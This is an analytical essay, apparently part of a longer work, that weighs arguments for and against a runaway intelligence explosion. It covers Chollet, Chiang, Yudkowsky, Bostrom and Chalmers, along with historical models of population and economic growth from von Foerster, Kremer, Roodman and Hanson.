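| Genetic score for cognitive performance, West Eurasia | Last 10,000 years | About 10,000 years |
| Intelligence-test scores | 1909 to 2013 | About 50 years |

The three rows measure different things, so only their pace is comparable. Taken at face value, the rise in test scores would put the average person of 1913 at about 72 on the 2013 scale, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. James Flynn, the trend's namesake, thought this absurd and argued that modern life had trained people in the abstract reasoning that the tests reward.

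The record of intelligence test scores is the closest thing to an experiment in deliberate self-improvement by individual minds. Societies put great effort into education, and better-educated people went on to run the schools. Scores rose by about two standard deviations in a century, with no sign that each gain sped up the next.

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

Accumulated culture has grown much more than brains or test scores. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. François Chollet based his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* on a similar distinction.

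Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, and that the brain is specialised for the problems it meets in that setting. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire language or ordinary human abilities. Chollet concludes that tuning the brain cannot raise a mind's intelligence indefinitely while everything around it stays the same.

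He also argues that if the brain were the main source of problem-solving power, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and he says they do not. In his view, most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, computers, mathematics and science. He argues that no single person could build a superhuman AI, though a civilisation might over a long time, and that a single AI would be no more able to build its own successor.

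Chollet argues that recursive self-improvement is already happening, because people use their tools to make better tools, and that AI will join this process as earlier inventions did. He thinks the process has produced only linear progress, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, and because researchers need longer training and become more specialised as knowledge grows. For example, he argues that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

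An earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), gave a mathematical version. It models a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that a career's effort allows. Averaged over 100 simulations, the first researcher's contribution was worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Later researchers may achieve no more than earlier ones, even with more colleagues and better tools.

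He then applied the idea to an AI that studies AI. Each discovery helps it make the next one sooner, but is worth only a fixed fraction of the last. The AI's total knowledge and speed both approach a ceiling, and because new discoveries keep losing value, its rate of progress falls towards zero.

The ceiling follows from the assumption that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, much like Walsh's machine, whose gains halve each time. Chollet allows that progress could be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remain, and that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could keep up linear progress, or do better if those resources grew fast enough. An AI that makes computing cheaper would supply some of that growth itself, and his model leaves this feedback out.

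Calling progress in physics "linear" also involves a judgement about how important each discovery is. Progress in physics has no agreed unit, and as with chess ratings, a steady rise on one scale can be exponential on another. Chollet's comparison still shows that a huge increase in the number of scientists did not bring an obviously huge increase in major discoveries.

### Chiang on individuals and societies

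Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in *The New Yorker* in 2021. He observed that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has worked out how to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a mind more intelligent than one's own. If intelligent people knew how to produce intelligence simply because they were intelligent, someone should have done this by now.

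He also described a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. A good compiler can compile its own code to produce a faster version of itself. Compiling the same code again with the faster version gives no further gain, because that would require somebody to think of a better way to compile.

Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement exists, "not at the level of individuals but at the level of human civilization". Scientists build on one another's work, and a new tool or notation helps people who had no part in inventing it. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries quotes this passage and agrees with most of it, but objects in *Until Its Time Comes* that Chiang imagines an AI program improving itself in isolation, when real AI systems develop in constant contact with people and their data.

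This objection weakens Chiang's conclusion considerably. Even if improvement needs a civilisation's worth of knowledge and many contributors, an AI trained on human writing and connected to human software already has access to much of that knowledge, and developers can run many copies of it. Chiang's point about IQ is harder to answer, because a system can be very capable without being able to identify what makes it capable.

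### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded. He accepts that every mind depends on its environment, but sees no reason to think a new mind would be slow to learn from its surroundings. He adds that some minds cope with a far wider range of environments than others, since humans have walked on the Moon while octopuses live in the sea.

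He also does not think the limits of human genius reveal the limits of intelligence. All humans share nearly the same design, so the differences between them cover only a tiny part of the possible range. Einstein's brain, for example, was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster.

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no individual could have rediscovered it alone. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and surpassed that knowledge after playing against itself for three days, which shows that a single system can sometimes overtake what a civilisation has accumulated.

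Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules are a perfect simulation of the game, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games in days. Some AI work, such as making a piece of code run faster, shares these features. But finding out whether a new training method produces a better model at full scale may require a long and expensive run. Go is a counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo civilisation, but it does not show how much of AI research resembles Go.

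Yudkowsky also rejects the claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly, and points to the exponential growth of the world economy. He largely agrees with Chollet about the recent pace of science, and blames it on human institutions and on the limits of human brains, which cannot hold all of a field's knowledge and have to learn it from scratch in each generation.

He replies to the claim that self-improvement is nothing new by noting that feedback loops differ enormously in speed. Compound interest and the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb are both positive feedback loops. The slowness of one loop is therefore weak evidence that another loop with different parts will also be slow.

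### The loop that people never closed

The stronger objection behind these replies is that people have barely changed the brain itself. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on how a machine that improves itself would be different: "it improves the intelligence that does the improving." Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Hanson that the two later published as a book.

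The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, makes the difference clear:

R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average minus the whole population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents pass on to their offspring.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the heritability of test scores is 0.5 and that parents, weighted by their number of children, score one point above the population average. The next generation would then score half a point higher. At 25 years per generation, the average would rise by two points a century and take 1,500 years to rise by 30 points.

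After those 1,500 years the population is much more intelligent, but the next 30 points take another 1,500 years, because nothing in the equation makes a more intelligent population evolve faster. This corresponds to p = 0 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. Gains in intelligence would speed up later gains only if people used their greater intelligence to change the selection, shorten the generations or alter the genes directly.

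The equation also suggests that the brain grew slowly because selection was weak and inconsistent. If an animal breeder let only the top fifth of a herd reproduce, the parents would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the herd's average. With a heritability of 0.5, the trait would rise by 0.7 standard deviations in one generation. Over the long term, the human brain grew by an average of about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than 6,000 times slower than the herd's trait would rise. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but most of these changes cancelled out over time.

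The history of the brain provides very little evidence about how hard it is for an intelligent designer to improve intelligence, because no designer was trying to improve it. Natural selection may not even have favoured greater intelligence. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses a model that reproduces many features of human brain and body growth. In the model, selection acts on fertility, and the large brain evolves as a by-product.

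However, culture can affect which brains natural selection favours, so people may have influenced their own brains without intending to. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains might grow because larger ones let animals store and use more knowledge, much of it learned from others. More knowledge then makes a larger brain more useful. The faster brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species fits such a loop. But the loop would have worked through births and deaths over hundreds of thousands of years, and culture kept growing after brain volume stopped increasing.

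### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky also uses human evolution as evidence for a sharp rise. Human brains are three to four times larger than chimpanzee brains, which measure between 307 and 461 cubic centimetres according to *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*. People have sent rockets to the Moon, while chimpanzees have not built even a simple engine. A fairly small change in brain design seems to have produced an enormous change in what a species can do.

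In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly to test arguments that machines cannot greatly surpass people. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and larger brains are also harder to coordinate. If such facts kept machines from greatly surpassing people, they would also have kept people from greatly surpassing chimpanzees. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that much greater intelligence is impossible or useless, but it does not address how quickly machines would reach it.

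In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that chimpanzees are poor engineers partly because they were never selected for engineering. When selection began to favour the abilities behind culture and technology, they could improve quickly because they had not been selected for before. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. Each generation should therefore already be close to the best they know how to build, which leaves less room for a sudden jump.

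The argument is plausible where developers can measure the abilities they want. It is weaker for abilities they do not know how to measure or train, because a model might suddenly acquire one as a side effect. If that ability were useful for AI research, progress could jump even though developers had been optimising for usefulness all along.

Cultural accumulation offers a different explanation of the gap. Magnus Vinding and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, stress that a person's abilities depend heavily on what other people have worked out. A modern engineer who had instead grown up alone in a forest would not have built a rocket, or even invented writing. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about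 space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from others.

The timing also fits this explanation. If human brains reached roughly their present size 300,000 years ago, people lived without farming for more than 95% of the time since. The brain made farming and rockets possible, but most of the visible gap between people and chimpanzees appeared while the brain stayed about the same size.

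Culture cannot explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become an engineer. The human brain may have passed a threshold at which each generation learned a little more than the last one forgot, so knowledge began to accumulate. In that case, a small biological change could have had an enormous effect, but only after many thousands of years.

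It is unclear whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that gave people their advantage over chimpanzees and cannot gain that advantage a second time. They might pass another threshold, such as being able to do every part of AI research without help, but the chimpanzee comparison gives no reason to expect one at any particular level of ability.

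### What carries over to machines

Developers can edit, copy and speed up an AI system in ways they can't with a brain. A copy keeps everything the original has learned, whereas each human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education. But developers who can change a system may not know which changes will help, so Chiang's point about IQ still applies. AI systems also start from human culture, which saves them thousands of years of discovery. Once they have absorbed it, they need experiments to find new knowledge, as people do.

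The human record refutes the simple argument that intelligence, a long time and a desire to improve are enough to make a mind's abilities explode. Advocates of a runaway have to identify something that machines can do and people could not, and editing and copying their own minds are reasonable candidates. If these abilities are the difference, the slow growth of the human brain is weak evidence of how fast machines will improve, because human minds could not edit or copy themselves.

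The growth of culture is better evidence for the critics, because people used their discoveries to make further discoveries and could redesign their tools and schools and reorganise their research. AI research will face some of the same obstacles, including slow experiments and ideas that become harder to find, but it will avoid others, such as having to teach everything again to each new generation.

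In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed at the effect of speed alone. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster and had computers to work with, but could do no new experiments in physics or biology, he thought progress might speed up by only 50 times, because they would have to rely on smaller and quicker computing experiments. If computers were 1,000 times faster but researchers worked at their present speed, he thought progress would probably speed up by no more than five times. He gave no data for either figure. A 50-fold increase would fit ten years of progress into about ten weeks. That would certainly count as an intelligence explosion, but it would be 20 million times smaller than a billion-fold one.

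## Population, output and the hyperbola in human history

Human societies sped up enormously while human brains stayed about the same size. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, which imply the following growth rates.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | Under 0.00073% | Over 95,000 years |
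| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

For most of this time, population is a rough gauge of technology, because until the last two centuries better tools and crops mainly allowed more people to live at the same low standard. By the 1960s, population was growing more than 2,700 times as fast as it had before 10,000 BC. The brain has changed slowly over millennia, but society has changed much faster.

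### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering staff at the University of Illinois, published a formula for this acceleration in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that a growing population slows its own growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. *Doomsday* argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and grow faster.

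They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. Since the power is almost exactly 1, population doubles whenever the time left before 2026.87 halves. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to p of about 2.

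The formula gives an infinite population at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. 13 November was also Heinz von Foerster's birthday, and *Ingenious* (2020), from the university's alumni association (UIAA), calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The original article predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

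The pattern behind the joke was fairly stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

When the date passed last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with Kremer's figures for 1960 and 1990 and United Nations figures for later years.

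| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years after publication. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the real population was still above the formula's prediction. But the annual growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half, while the formula required it to keep rising, to 3% by 1994. The total stayed on track for a quarter of a century after the peak because growth in the 1950s and 1960s had been faster than the formula required.

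### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered little explanation of how a larger population would come to grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, with a loop of three steps:

1. More people have more ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and an invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If A is the level of technology, its percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is the research productivity of one person.
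2. Better technology produces more food. Output is AN^α, where α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last.
3. More food supports more people. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, which makes N proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Kremer suggests about a third as a generous value for 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners. A 1% improvement in technology then supports about 3% more people.

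These extra people have more ideas, and the loop begins again. Putting the steps together gives

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is again hyperbolic growth with p = 2. Nobody in the model becomes more intelligent, and g never changes. All the acceleration comes from the number of people and from the knowledge they share.

The loop also explains why progress took so long to speed up. Modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, but farming, metalworking, writing and cities all date from the last 10,000 years, as *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out. In Kremer's model, a population of a few million would be expected to progress this slowly, however capable each person was.

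Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods since one million BC. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. For the four million people alive in 10,000 BC, that relationship predicts growth of 0.002% a year, compared with 0.0045% in the data. When he let the power vary, his estimates corresponded to values of p between about 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

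Such a correlation cannot show that population caused the acceleration, because anything else that grew at an ever faster rate would fit too. So Kremer looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut land bridges and left five regions with almost no contact with each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology and the densest populations by about 1500, when Columbus's voyages had just restored contact.

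| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainlanders' boomerang and spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, off Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if population made no difference to technology, the chance of the five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

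The result is striking, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, soil, and the plants and animals available for farming. Kremer's model also fits the order of the regions better than the size of the differences in density between them. To reproduce the density of the Old World, he had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his historical data. Even then, the model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the figure in the table. He thought poor estimates of the starting populations might explain part of the discrepancy.

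### World output and the year 2047

Kremer's model treats plagues and wars as noise around a smooth curve. In reality a plague leaves fewer inventors, so it can delay progress for centuries. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model in which such shocks feed into later growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Informally, his equation is

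growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s sets the pace, and δ allows for losses such as decay and forgetting. If B is above zero, a larger economy tends to grow faster. His preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. The data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars.

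Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In a set of twenty, one economy reached infinity by 3000 BC, and others had not by AD 5000. When he started the simulations from the real economy of 2019, the median date for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Other selections of the data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

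The model fits the last two centuries badly. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations for each date, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On a smooth hyperbola with p = 1.55 and a singularity in 2047, output would have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of about 3.7% a year.

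Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he does not dismiss the forecast, because it has a basis in ordinary economics. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes it four. If people invest those four units in the same way, each input grows from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Standard models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the economy does not affect. When Roodman removed that assumption, output almost never grew steadily. It either exploded or decayed, and under broadly plausible settings it usually exploded, even if each advance made the next one harder.

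The better-measured part of the record supports Roodman's critics. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with remarkably little change in pace. Roodman replies that no equally simple theory explains such steadiness, so it may be a pause in acceleration lasting a century or two. When he modelled an economy that consumes its natural resources, the explosion turned abruptly into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

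### Separate eras of exponential growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) instead found that world output over two million years fits a sum of four exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 860 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial economy. A fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, smooths the transition from farming to industry.

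Hanson's model of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours Hanson's model, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three.

Kremer's own figures also support Hanson's reading. World population grew from 7 million in 4000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, doubling about every 870 years, and then doubled about every 950 years until 1600. In Kremer's simple model, a 24-fold rise in population should have made the growth rate 24 times higher. Instead the rate barely changed for more than five thousand years, much as it would in a single exponential era. Kremer attributes this to wars and epidemics, especially the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the fall of the Ming dynasty.

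The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to decide between these readings. In his view, Kremer's main statistical result shows little more than that growth is faster now than it used to be, and historians cannot tell whether it was already accelerating in the centuries before the industrial revolution. He also cited radiocarbon research suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions.

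The weaknesses in the data are easy to find:

- One widely used database puts the uncertainty in world population at 75% either way for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Published estimates often agree because their compilers copied from one another.
- For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct estimate of income per person, so he assumed that it rose in step with population.
- Hanson used an estimate of half a million people living between a million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that the area and population density given in the original source imply 9.65 million, and the scientist who had published it readily accepted that there was probably an error.

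Some of these problems have little effect on Roodman's date. The median moved from 2047 to 2050 when he lowered all the early figures by the full margin of uncertainty, and to 2043 when he raised them. But these checks only cover the possibility that the early totals are too high or too low, not the possibility that growth rose between them in a few jumps rather than smoothly. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating pattern in his own arguments about AI, calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

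Under Hanson's reading, future growth could still be fast. In his preferred version of the model, each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He calculated that if the next transition resembles earlier ones, the world economy would double about every two weeks, and the change could come within a century. The estimate rests on three transitions, the first of which links the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

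That version has also overestimated recent growth. It gave the industrial era a doubling time of 6.3 years, with this faster mode overtaking the older one around 2020. The actual doubling after 2000 took 19 years. Both the hyperbola and Hanson's preferred exponentials, fitted to thousands of years of acceleration, implied that growth should have sped up by now.

### Why population stopped following the curve

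Kremer's explanation is that people became richer. His simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to the food supply, but in practice families can only grow so fast. As the population rises, technology improves faster and faster, until births cannot keep up and income per person climbs above subsistence.

Higher incomes at first allow more children to survive, but later lead to smaller families, because time spent raising children costs more in lost wages, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents spend more on each child's education. Population growth then slows even though technology is still improving. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for families of just over two children to avert the doomsday they had predicted, but doubted that this would be easy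 to achieve.

The change meant that more output no longer produced more people, although more people still produced more ideas and more ideas still produced more output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain why world output accelerated over ten thousand years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150 years.

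A more general version of the equation for ideas, which Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, makes the effect of the missing link clear:

dA/dt = gNA^φ

The number φ sets how far existing technology helps people to find more. With φ = 1, this is Kremer's simple model. With φ below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that each further percentage gain takes more work. Suppose that φ = 0, so that each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology every year. The outcome then depends on what happens to N:

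- if a 1% gain in technology supports 3% more people, as in Kremer's farming economy, growth is hyperbolic, and p for population is about 1.67;
- if population grows by 1% a year whatever happens to technology, technology also settles at 1% a year, which is exponential growth;
- if population stays constant, technology improves by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

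The difficulty of finding ideas is the same in all three cases. A society can therefore go from hyperbolic growth to steady or slowing growth without its researchers becoming less able.

### Copies in place of births

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *1960* (2019) that the slowdown in population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. An economy that produces more can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system on them. If those copies do research as well as people, more output will again lead to more researchers. Solomonoff's 1985 model, which assumed a fixed annual budget for artificial computer scientists, was an early version of this loop.

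Copies also avoid the long wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up, though not the wait for chips, power and experiments.

Human history is a useful precedent for those who expect an explosion. Annual population growth rose more than 450-fold, from 0.0045% just after 10,000 BC to 2.1% in 1968, with no improvement in the brain. AI could accelerate progress by the same route even if it is only slightly more intelligent than people, because the route requires only more minds of the same quality and a way for them to share what they learn.

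The critics can point out that the acceleration stopped 58 years before the date in the formula. Population had doubled about ten times between the beginning of farming and that point, and has doubled only a little more than once since. The acceleration ended because of a change in how people lived, and there was no sign of that change in two thousand years of population figures. A feedback loop made of AI systems could also stop working at some step, for reasons that its early growth curve does not reveal. And since human brains did not improve during the acceleration, it is no evidence that greater intelligence would make the next gain easier.

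The strength of the new link also matters. In Kremer's farming economy, a 1% gain in technology supported about 3% more people. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed, and a 1% gain in software efficiency lets those chips run 1% more copies. If φ is again 0, the number of researchers rises in proportion to technology, and growth is exponential, with p = 1. If the same gain also earned enough money to buy 1% more chips, there would be about 2% more copies, and growth would be hyperbolic, with p = 2. But if φ were −1, meaning that the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster, p would be 1 even with the extra chips.

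## Whether greater intelligence makes the next gain easier

Population growth sped up for ten thousand years without anyone becoming more intelligent. The argument for a runaway intelligence explosion adds the premise that a more intelligent designer improves on itself by at least as large a proportion as its predecessor did. David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each tried to state that premise precisely.

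### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a proof by induction. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its creator's intelligence by some margin. If every machine in the series builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence. Chalmers's target was machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

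The proof is valid, so the dispute is about its premise. Chalmers supports the premise with the proportionality thesis, which says that if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. The thesis only needs to hold for one type of machine over perhaps a hundred rounds of design.

He also describes how it might fail, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The table compares that series with constant gains, starting from an intelligence of 100 on some scale.

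| Round | Gain of 10% every round | Gains that halve each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 121 |

After three rounds the two machines are still fairly close. After a hundred, one is more than 10,000 times as intelligent as the other.

Constant gains are still not enough for a sharp explosion. At 10% a year, a thousandfold rise takes 73 years. Chalmers gets a faster result by adding a "speed explosion" like the one in Hutter's example, with each machine twice as fast as the last as well as 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years. After ten generations, a day and a half before the four years are up, the machine is 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so almost all of the acceleration comes from the assumption about speed.

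The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that an argument that works on one measure will fail on another, such as its logarithm. A scale can also make the thesis true by definition. Scoring the nth machine at 1.1^n makes every gain 10%, even for the machine that stalls at 121. The thesis is therefore a claim about the world only if the scale is chosen independently of the series.

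Chalmers therefore allows any "self-amplifying" capacity to take the place of intelligence in the argument. Programming ability would qualify if any increase in it let programmers create systems that were better at programming by at least the same proportion. An explosion in that ability would matter beyond programming only if it also increased other abilities, such as skill at science.

In his 2012 reply to twenty-six commentaries on the paper, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the "key issue" and regretted that none of them had focused on it. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that machines could get so far beyond people. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out gains smaller than the first. This keeps the proof valid, but it doesn't show that anyone could build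 a series of machines with gains that large.

The same reply includes a parody of Good's argument, suggested by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. A "superteacher" is better at teaching than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that the limited capacity of pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns, and that AI design may differ from teaching in this respect. Because the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone cannot make an intelligence explosion likely, and the case for one has to rest on facts about AI design.

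### Design effort and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the premise into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. By definition, progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Forecasting progress requires further assumptions about how the two quantities change as the machine improves.

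*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. In the model, people's effort is constant, the machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, the two are equal at the start, and recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The table changes only the last assumption and keeps everything else the same, including the initial rate of progress.

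| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| halves | Infinite | Just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 3 times the start | 13 years |
| doubles | 2.1 times the start | 2,100 years |

In all three cases the machine does more of the design work as it improves. The outcome depends on whether the remaining work gets easier or harder.

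### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much extra thinking an AI gains when it invests its thinking in better algorithms or in faster or additional computers, and then reinvests the gains. He illustrates the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

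Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, and uses it to separate three positions:

- Returns below 1 give an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the gain from a quantity of thinking is only its logarithm. A million units of work then yield a gain of 6 (in base 10), and reinvesting that gain raises it by less than three millionths.
- Returns slightly above 1 give an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system pulls far ahead. He attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
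- Returns well above 1, with quick reinvestment, give an "intelligence explosion". A system rewrites its software or gets access to many more existing computers, and so improves greatly before it needs any new chip factories.

In support of the last position, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence that improvements to a brain do not quickly become much harder to find. But natural selection did not become a better designer over that time, so the comparison does not show how much a better designer helps.

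### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumption that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Thorstad first argues that growth of this kind is so unusual that claims about it require very strong evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, whereas Bostrom considered a takeoff within minutes, days or months highly likely. The demand for strong evidence is fair, but it is not evidence that growth will be slow. Acceleration is also less unusual than Thorstad suggests, since human population growth became several hundred times faster before it slowed. But an acceleration that continues across many orders of magnitude of intelligence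 would have no precedent.

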